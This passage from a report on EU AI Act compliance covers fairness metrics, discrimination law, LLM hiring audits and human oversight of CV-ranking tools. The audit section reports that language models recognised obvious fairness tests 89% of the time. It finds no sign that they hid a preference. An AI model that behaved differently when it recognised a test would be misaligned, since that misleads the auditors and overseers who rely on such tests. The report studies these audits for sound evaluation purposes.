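| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 84% | 67% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ N | 86% | 88% |

The tool has equal error rates for A and B, so it meets the standard that computer scientists call equalised odds. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, by 14 percentage points. It also fails on precision, since a third of the people it shortlists from B are unqualified, compared with a sixth of those from A.

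Accuracy, the figure a provider is most likely to declare under Article 15, is slightly higher for B, but only because B has more unqualified people to reject. A tool that rejected everyone in B would still be 80% accurate for that group.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic, so better engineering won't remove it. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then:

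selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p of A − p of B), here 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. That is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery. Precision has a similar formula:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (TPR ÷ FPR) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

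This gives 8 × 0.667 = 5.33 for A, a precision of 84%, and 8 × 0.25 = 2 for B, or 67%. With equal error rates and different values of p, the two precisions can match only if the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. A tool that made no mistakes would still select 40% of A and 20% of B.

A provider can choose a different standard by moving the cut-off score for each group. The figures in the last two rows are invented, but a single scoring model could produce them:

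| Standard | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 38% and 24% | 80% and 80% | 84% and 67% |
| Equal selection rates | 31% and 31% | 68% and 88% | 87% and 56% |
| Equal precision | 38% and 12% | 80% and 50% | 84% and 84% |

Equal selection rates keep the shortlist at 620 names but reduce the number of qualified people on it from 480 to 445. Equal precision is much worse for B, because the tool now misses half of B's qualified applicants. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the tool as "equally reliable for every group".

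Buyers may not see such figures. *Designing for Ethical AI* used personnel data to test eight tools that build models automatically, and found that very few show fairness metrics by group. The thesis recommends looking at several metrics together because they can't all be equal across groups. That is a sensible way to diagnose unfairness, but someone still has to decide which gap to close.

### Which measure fits which legal test

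The natural test for direct discrimination is to compare the system's results for two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. A reproducible difference is a problem regardless of the group averages, because the law protects the individual applicant.

A claim of indirect discrimination needs group figures. Selection rates are the best evidence of a particular disadvantage, because they show who was rejected without relying on anyone's opinion of who deserved to be selected. In the example, the rates of 38% and 24% would give members of group B a good starting point for a claim. The employer would then have to justify the tool, and could use error rates to argue that it finds 80% of qualified people in both groups.

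If the tool found 80% of the good accountants in A and 60% in B, that defence would mostly fail. Even with equal rates, the employer has to show that it needs the criteria behind the score. Marking applicants down for career gaps is unnecessary if the employer could find nearly as many good accountants without doing so.

Selection rates can also mislead if they combine different decisions. Suppose a university's medicine course admits 10% of applicants and its engineering course 50%, regardless of sex. If 800 women apply for medicine and 200 for engineering, while 200 men apply for medicine and 800 for engineering, the university admits 18% of the women and 42% of the men, although neither course treats them differently. Meding cites a metric by Wachter and colleagues (2021) intended to connect fairness measurement with the Court's case law. It compares groups within categories such as these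 courses.

The choice of categories matters because comparing applicants only within a category treats differences between categories as legitimate. It is reasonable to compare applicants within each course, but comparing them only with others who have equally long career gaps would hide the problem the test should find.

Some duties have no statistical equivalent. Directive 2000/78/EC requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities, such as extra time in an online assessment. A tool with perfect parity between disabled and other applicants can still be unusable for a blind applicant.

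The metric should also match how people use the tool. The university's staff expect to read about 6,000 files, so the metric should show how many qualified people in each group the tool ranks below 6,000th. An average over all 20,000 scores could look acceptable even if the errors cluster around that rank.

### The four-fifths rule

Many fairness tests use a threshold from the United States. Under 1978 federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio is 24 ÷ 38 = 0.63, so the tool fails. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) uses this threshold in an audit procedure meant to put the AI Act's documentation and risk-management duties into practice.

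The four-fifths rule can serve as an internal warning, but EU law has no such threshold. The Court of Justice has looked for a "considerably smaller percentage" without fixing a number. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89, met a British rule that required two years' service for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court thought that these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A provider whose ratio has been 0.85 for six years therefore cannot assume that passing the four-fifths test protects it.

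The ratio can also be misleading when selection rates are very high or very low. If an exam tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which looks acceptable, but women fail four times as often as men. When numbers are small, one person can decide the result. The employer has 600 applicants, 30 of them from a minority, and shortlists 40. The selection rates are equal if two of the 40 are from the minority, but the ratio drops to 0.49 if only one is.

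Forster and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme for job-matching systems. The system has to produce a new ranking if a fairness metric crosses a preset threshold, but only logs smaller deviations and takes them into account later. This scheme suits the idea of a persistent gap better than a single pass mark does. The provider still has to choose the thresholds and should record its reasons.

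### If "qualified" is a biased label

Calculating error rates and precision requires knowing who is qualified. Suppose group B contains 300 qualified people, but past recruiters wrongly marked 100 of them as unsuitable. If the tool treats these 100 like everyone else with that label, it shortlists ten of them. It then finds 160 + 10 = 170 of B's 300 qualified people, or 57%, against 80% in group A. The provider's report would still show 80% for both groups because it relies on the recruiters' labels.

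A tool can therefore pass an error-rate test even if it has faithfully copied the recruiters' prejudice. Selection rates don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to report them even if the provider thinks equal error rates are the fairer standard. If selection rates differ a lot and error rates don't, the next step is to check the labels.

Equal selection rates have the opposite weakness, because they ignore real differences. If far more women than men hold a nursing diploma, a hospital that shortlists the same share of each sex for a nursing post would have to pass over qualified women.

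### Corrections that may themselves discriminate

Developers can correct a gap before, during or after training, and reweighting is done before. If the 2,000 applicants in the example were training data, half would belong to B and 30% would be qualified. Qualified members of B would make up 15% of the data if group and qualification were unrelated, but they make up only 10%. Each of them therefore gets a weight of 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, while each qualified member of A gets 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. The model then learns from weighted data in which group and qualification are unrelated.

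To apply a constraint during training, the developer adds a penalty to the error being minimised, for instance λ × |TPR of A − TPR of B|. A larger λ narrows the gap between the groups' true positive rates but increases errors overall. Group-specific thresholds are applied after training and don't change the model. For example, the employer might invite members of A who score at least 70 points and members of B who score at least 64.

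This last method openly treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. The closest case law concerns positive action for women in public employment:

- ***Kalanke*** (1995): Bremen automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. The Court rejected this because the priority was absolute and unconditional.
- ***Marschall*** (1997): North Rhine-Westphalia had a similar rule, but reasons specific to a male candidate could tip the balance in his favour. The Court accepted it, provided that every application received an objective assessment.
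- ***Badeck*** (2000): Hesse guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented. The Court accepted this because an interview is an opportunity and not yet a job.
- ***Abrahamsson*** (2000): Sweden gave professorships to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better qualified ones. The Court rejected this as disproportionate.

If the scores measure merit correctly, a cut-off of 64 for women and 70 for men closely resembles the rule in *Abrahamsson*, at least when the tool effectively decides who gets the job. Under *Badeck*, employers have more freedom when drawing up a shortlist. A rule that prefers women only among candidates with equal scores, and lets a recruiter depart from it for individual reasons, is close to the one in *Marschall*. If the rule allows no exceptions, as tends to be the case with software, it is close to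 the one in *Kalanke*.

A lower threshold for women is harder to assess if the scores are wrong. Suppose paired tests show that the ranker gives women six points too few for identical CVs. A woman with 64 points is then as good as a man with 70, and the lower threshold only restores equal treatment. This argument is strong, but it applies only to the women whose scores the tests show to be too low. If the bias affects only women with career gaps, a lower threshold for all women overcorrects for most of them, and a man with 69 points has a legitimate complaint.

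Reweighting and constraints are easier to defend because the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input and applies one rule to everybody. However, a model trained to select more women may start to give higher scores for proxies for being a woman, such as a women's football club on the CV. A constraint that forces equal selection rates regardless of qualifications is also closer to a quota than one that equalises error rates.

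The positive-action clauses in the directives address member states, so a private employer that wants to do more than correct errors should check whether national law allows it. The AI Act does not itself permit such measures. Recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus calls bias correction a "substantial public interest", but it does so to justify using sensitive data, not treating applicants unequally.

Such problems also arise outside hiring. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that the dating app Breeze was justified in suspecting its own matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) discusses how hard it is, legally and technically, for such a company to fix the problem.

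The safest correction is usually to remove the cause of the unfairness for everyone. If the ranker marks people down for career gaps that don't matter for the job, the provider can stop counting those gaps for both men and women. No applicant then loses out because of their sex, and nobody has to know any applicant's sex to make the correction.

### What audits of language models have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models as CV screeners, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the US. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Fourteen models had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Another test, on thirteen of these models, compared men's and women's names. The table shows the gaps for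 five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

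GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favored white names. Its gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results, including Gemini's, are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. In the other test, ten of the 12 later models favored women.

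Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal in the direction of bias between generations of models. One model is weak evidence of how a whole generation behaved, but the audit does show that the direction of bias differs between models. A model that favours women does not solve the problem of bias, because EU law also protects men from discrimination.

The gaps look small, and the four-fifths rule would often miss them. If a model accepts 50% of white applicants and 47.9% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But when applications differ only in the name, about 210 of every 10,000 Black applicants lose an interview because of their name.

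Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated how much such results depend on the test's design. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four together. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 points less often than white ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 less to 0.2 more. For rankings in lending and triage, the test was too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as one reported in earlier research.

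This doesn't show that Gao and colleagues were wrong. Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, but Vohra and Ravikiran pooled its results with those of four other models and used different CVs and prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also used only 12 basic profiles per area, so it represents only a narrow range of real applicants.

The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their names. The candidate at the top of a list of four gained 0.11 places on average. An employer that enters CVs alphabetically could therefore favour some ethnic groups even if the system had no bias against particular names, because surnames are linked to ethnic origin. The employer can avoid this by shuffling the CVs and averaging the results of several runs.

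The models also tended to recognize obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them the same profile four times under different names and openly asked about the purpose, they identified a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That share fell to 2% with disguised tests, in which the applicants' quality also varied. The models always ranked the four identical profiles equally. They also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby, which suggests that they weren't hiding a preference. A provider should therefore avoid putting identical CVs side by side, because a tie between them reveals nothing.

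Even careful auditors can mistake a difference between applications for racial bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the models' ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. The effect was 0.01 points when they compared ratings of the same applications.

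Both audits used names that carry meaning for Americans. A tool for the Belgian or German market needs tests with, say, Moroccan or Turkish names, and with CVs that local recruiters find realistic.

For the admissions tool, changing names isn't enough, because an essay's style also reveals a lot about its author. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which models responded less favorably when a group was signaled indirectly, such as through dialect, than when it was named. The provider could have second-language writers rewrite 300 essays, ask teachers to confirm that the content is the same, and compare the scores. This costs more than swapping names, but it tests whether second-language style lowers scores, which is the bias the university should worry about.

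### Rulings on job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminates by sex. One case, in the Netherlands, began with an experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness posted real vacancies in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. An earlier Global Witness test had similar results, and in that test Facebook's delivery system, not the advertiser, chose the audience by sex.

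On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute found Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes. An experiment created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that Meta must also monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds.

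France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. It recommended that Meta make sure its job advertisements don't discriminate, but Meta rejected the ruling. Neither body can force Meta to comply, although courts may take their findings into account.

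The Dutch decision helps in choosing a metric. The evidence was who saw which advertisement, which is close to a selection rate, and nobody had to establish which users would have made good mechanics. If equally many men and women use Facebook, a man was ten times as likely as a woman to see the typically male jobs, a gap so large that no threshold was necessary. A CV ranker with selection rates of 38% and 24% would be a much closer case.

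It is less obvious why the discrimination counted as indirect. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on people's gender. If the system showed someone fewer mechanic jobs because she had registered as a woman, that looks like direct discrimination, which Meta could hardly have justified. Claiming indirect discrimination had a practical advantage, because the complainants only had to show the result and did not need access to the algorithm.

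### Feedback loops

Facebook's system learns from clicks, so if mostly men see an advertisement for mechanics, mostly men will click on it, and the system gets more evidence that the job interests men. Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after the sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take appropriate measures against any loops that occur.

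Suppose the employer's ranker updates itself after every vacancy. Half of the 600 applicants are women, and they are as suitable as the men, but a small initial bias puts 24 men and 16 women in the top 40. The recruiter reads these 40 files and invites a quarter of each group, six men and four women. If the ranker learns from all 600 applicants, it records invitations for 2% of men and 1.3% of women. Men then appear to be 1.5 times as suitable, so the ranker places women even lower for the next vacancy.

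Leaving out the unread CVs stops the bias from growing, because the recruiter invited 25% of both the men and the women whose files she opened. But the ranker still gets no data on the good female candidates at rank 41 and below. To provide it, the recruiter has to read some files that the ranker didn't recommend, for example ten random ones per vacancy. This takes perhaps an hour and also gives the provider the data it needs to check whether the gap between men and women is growing.

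*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a system processes in use no longer resemble the data it was originally tested on. The accuracy figure in the instructions may then also be out of date. A provider of a learning system should therefore keep a fixed test set that the ranker never learns from, and measure accuracy and selection rates on it after each update.

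Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops is limited to systems that "continue to learn". Many providers instead sell a fixed model and replace it once a year with a version trained on their customers' latest decisions. This creates the same loop, only more slowly. Article 15(4) probably doesn't cover it, but Article 10 does, because last year's decisions have become training data.

Applicants' behaviour can also create a feedback loop. If women rarely see or get certain jobs, fewer may train for them or apply, and the next dataset will contain fewer qualified women for reasons no longer related to the software's errors. Forster and colleagues cite research on support for job seekers in which the long-term effects of an intervention differed substantially from the short-term ones. A correction that closes the gap this year may therefore be too weak or too strong in three years, and the provider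 will notice only if it keeps measuring.

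## Making human oversight effective

Careful data checks and testing do not remove every error, so the Act relies on people to catch those that remain. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint suitable overseers. Their task is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

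*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an overseer doesn't have to be involved in every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. An admissions officer who watches 20,000 scores for odd patterns and can suspend the tool may therefore oversee it better than a clerk who clicks "confirm" on each one.

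### What the provider must build in

Article 14(3) requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the CV ranker could add a button that moves an applicant up the list, a log of such changes and a view that hides the score. It could leave it to the employer to give recruiters enough reading time, but it must tell the employer that they need it.

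Article 14(1) requires appropriate interface tools as part of the design, so a provider can't just sell a bare ranked list with a note asking recruiters to be careful, even though the words "either one or both", read alone, would allow it. If the software can't reopen a rejected application, instructions won't help a recruiter who spots a mistake. Oversight measures must also match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so a ranker that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only sorts files.

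Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The recruiter should know, for instance, that the provider tested the ranker only on Dutch CVs.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias,** the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 80 doesn't mean that the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well.
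- **(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output,** or decide not to use the system at all.
- **(e) Intervene or stop the system,** so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping a system in a safe state is easier to picture for a robot than for a tool that ranks job applicants. If the employer stops the tool halfway through a vacancy, some applicants may already have received a rejection. In a reasonable safe state, no rejection would go out until a recruiter had looked at the affected applications.

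Ability (b) is a weaker requirement than it seems, since a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The Act also doesn't require a second person to review a CV. Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to verify a result separately before the deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification.

### The people the deployer appoints

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer's overseer should know the job well enough to recognise a good accountant with an unusual CV. A trainee who needs her manager's signature to invite anyone ranked below 40th doesn't have the necessary authority.

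Article 4, on AI literacy, covers everyone who operates or uses AI on an organisation's behalf. Since the Omnibus, organisations must support these people's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any specific level. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

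The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so overseers still need the training their task requires. But if an employer appoints one compliance officer to oversee a CV ranker that 20 recruiters use every day, only the officer clearly falls under this stricter rule, even though the recruiters decide which CVs to open. An employer that wants its oversight to work should appoint and train the recruiters as well.

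### Experiments with biased advice

Early experiments gave little reason to expect people to correct a machine's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computed risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap, because they anchored on the number.

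*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in CV screening. The researchers gave 528 people in the US four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Two of the applicants were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who left out the fifth therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations. The table gives the estimated probability that they picked both white applicants, based on 1,526 rounds.

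| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white applicant | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

In the 90% case, participants usually picked one non-white applicant as well, so white applicants got about 63% of the places. That is still a large shift from the 50% they got when there was no advice, given that the applicants were of equal quality.

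Participants also had little chance of noticing the bias. A fair tool that recommended two of the four qualified applicants at random would choose both white ones in a sixth of rounds, so seeing this once doesn't show that the tool is biased. Following the advice let participants make a difficult choice quickly without lowering the quality of the selection. They weren't professional recruiters, but a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time has the same problem.

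Some participants took an implicit-association test, a common exercise in bias training, before they screened CVs. According to the paper, this can raise the selection of applicants who don't fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence for relying on such training.

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done in an earlier task, such as adding up numbers. 460 participants decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality,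 and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic one. On their own, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

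Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the AI less closely than participants in the American experiment did, perhaps because the Americans were choosing between equally good applicants and had less reason to resist. In both experiments, though, the system's bias carried over into the final decisions.

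The researchers had also warned the European participants that the generic system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the grade each applicant got for being a man or a woman. This information comes close to what abilities (a) to (c) require, but it wasn't enough to make the participants' oversight effective.

Money may be part of the reason, since most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. In later interviews, 13 of them said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

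### A job portal where oversight helped

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, made an AI's selection of candidates fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could check or skip this list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in this database.

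The table shows a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means parity. The first row shows what this ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the software's top candidates automatically.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.79 |
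| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

The ratio also rose with the attention recruiters gave a CV. When they checked the recommendations, it was 0.73 for CVs they saw in a list, 0.78 for those they opened and 0.85 for people they contacted.

Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy. Without randomisation, the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect differences between the jobs. The improvement on the AI's own list is more convincing because it is based on the same vacancies. The ratio was 0.71 for the software's top candidates and 0.79 for those recruiters chose from its list. The study doesn't show whether the chosen candidates were better suited to the jobs, since Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

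Recruiters at Jobindex saw an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people. They could also search for candidates the software had missed, whereas the American participants had only four minutes and five CVs. The extra time and the ability to find candidates independently may explain the better result at Jobindex, but neither study tested this.

### When review reduces errors

People can also make a good system worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining people and AI tended to improve results when the AI was no better than the people and to worsen them when it was better, though simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern.

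Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong decisions but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones. She removes 30 errors and adds 45, so the total rises from 100 to 115, even though she left 95% of the correct decisions unchanged.

Write e for the tool's error rate, c for the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and r for the share of correct decisions that she reverses. The error rate after review is then:

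e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r, which is the same as:

c ÷ r > (1 − e) ÷ e

In the example, the reviewer corrects 6 errors but reverses 9 correct decisions, so her review adds errors overall. To reduce them, she would have to correct more than 45% of the tool's errors or reverse fewer than 3.3% of its correct decisions. At her current rates, her review would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong in more than one case in seven.

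The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for human review to improve its decisions. If the tool errs in only 2% of cases, review reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors the reviewer catches is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions they reverse. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors may therefore reverse at most 0.6% of the correct decisions. When an employer installs a more accurate ranking tool, a review that used to reduce errors can start to add them, even if the recruiters work exactly as before.

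The formula also suggests that training should not focus only on automation bias. At an error rate of 10%, raising c by one percentage point prevents one error per 1,000 decisions, while lowering r by one point prevents nine. Warnings against trusting the system too much may raise both c and r. Better guidance on when to override the system, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for, could do more good.

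Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are in hiring. Suppose the tool shortlisted 100 of the 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and rejected 900, 60 of them wrongly. On the shortlist, the same reviewer removes 12 errors and adds three. Among the rejections, she rescues 18 good applicants but lets in 42 unsuitable ones, a net increase of 24 errors. However, a good applicant who is rejected loses the chance of a job, while the employer wastes an interview on an unsuitable person who is shortlisted. Checking the rejections is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is at least two and a third times as bad as a wasted place on the shortlist.

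Human review can also create inequality between groups while reducing the total number of errors. Suppose there are 800 applicants from a majority and 200 from a minority, with an error rate of 10% in each group before review. The reviewer corrects 60% of the errors about the majority but only 20% of those about the minority, and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions in both groups. Total errors fall from 100 to 93, but while the majority's error rate falls to 8.5%, the minority's rises to 12.5%. An employer should therefore calculate the effect of review for each group as well as overall.

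### Which CVs to review

The employer's recruiter currently reads the top 40 of 600 CVs. The table compares other ways to use her time, assuming that each CV takes five minutes to read carefully.

| What she reads | Time | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 CVs | 50 hours | She can find an error anywhere | Loses most of the time the tool saves |
| The 560 rejected CVs | 47 hours | Protects the applicants with most to lose | Misses unsuitable people on the shortlist |
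| 60 random CVs | 5 hours | Shows how often the tool is wrong, and about whom | Rescues very few people |
| The 60 CVs the tool is least sure about | 5 hours | Finds the most errors per hour, if the tool knows its weak points | Misses errors about which the tool is confident |

Reviewing only the least certain decisions can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. In the example with 1,000 decisions, suppose the 200 least certain ones contain 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 18 of those errors and wrongly reverses seven of the 140 correct decisions. She does a fifth of the work and leaves 89 errors in total, compared with 115 if she had reviewed everything.

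But a tool that has learned to mark down career gaps may do so with high confidence, in which case its uncertainty figure won't flag those applicants. The employer therefore also needs to read some CVs chosen at random. A sensible plan would be to read the top 40, the next 40 and 20 random CVs from the rest, which takes a little over eight hours.

### Before or after the score

A recruiter who judges a CV before seeing its score can't anchor on that score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. If the recruiter and the tool disagree, a colleague can review the CV too.

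Reading every CV blind would defeat the purpose of the ranker, which the employer bought to avoid reading them all. Blind reading best suits the random sample, because those CVs can be selected without scores. Other methods can also work. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the recommendations first and then did their own search, and this sequence was associated with the fairest results.

### Reasons, uncertainty and time

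If the software shows that an applicant lost 12 points for a career gap, the recruiter can decide whether the gap matters for the job. Such explanations make a score easier to contest, but they can also make a bad score look well founded. Teodorescu and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", where an explanation tool wrongly suggests that a model is unbiased. The problem is greater if the software relies on another company's language model because, as Punzi and colleagues note, the software provider's lack of technical information also hampers the employer's oversight.

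Showing how uncertain a ranking is helps when a recruiter has to choose a cutoff. If the applicants ranked 35 to 60 are too close to separate, the software should show them as a group, because a recruiter who sees "41st" will assume that the applicant is worse than the one ranked 40th. Before the software shows confidence figures, the provider should check that they are accurate. Predictions made with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time.

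Recruiters need protected time in their work schedules to read CVs. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that this explains some of the monthly swings in their results. Limiting the number of CVs per day is probably more effective than setting a minimum time per CV, because a recruiter can leave a file open without reading it.

### Authority to depart from the ranking

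A recruiter has real authority if she can invite the applicant the tool ranked 200th without asking anyone. Many employers will want her to write down a reason, which lets them learn from her decisions. But if she has to give reasons only when she disagrees with the tool, agreeing becomes the easy option. The employer can avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where she agreed.

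Overrides need checking too. Some of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants went against the fair system's advice to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on things that only a person can judge, and giving overseers feedback on how their decisions turned out. An overseer might, for example, override the system because an applicant explained a gap convincingly on the phone, but a colleague should question an override justified only by "not a good fit".

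### Overseeing single cases and patterns

In the American experiment, each biased recommendation looked harmless by itself, so no rule about individual CVs solves the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone watches results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual obligations.

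For the CV ranker, the recruiter would handle single cases, an analyst would compare selection rates across many vacancies, and a compliance officer would have the power to suspend the tool. The analyst will often need the provider's pooled data, since one employer's numbers are usually too small. Under this division, the recruiter can be expected to notice that the tool missed a diploma, but not that it ranks older applicants 30 places too low on average.

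### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 doesn't say how to prove that oversight is effective. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines don't either, because they deal only with classification. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report that guidance on the obligations themselves is to follow. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches, checklists and empirical tests.

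A checklist covers whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can complete it in an afternoon, and a small company can afford it. But the participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have met several of its criteria, and the biased system still influenced them. The list could also keep growing without limit, for instance to include how long an overseer may work without a break.

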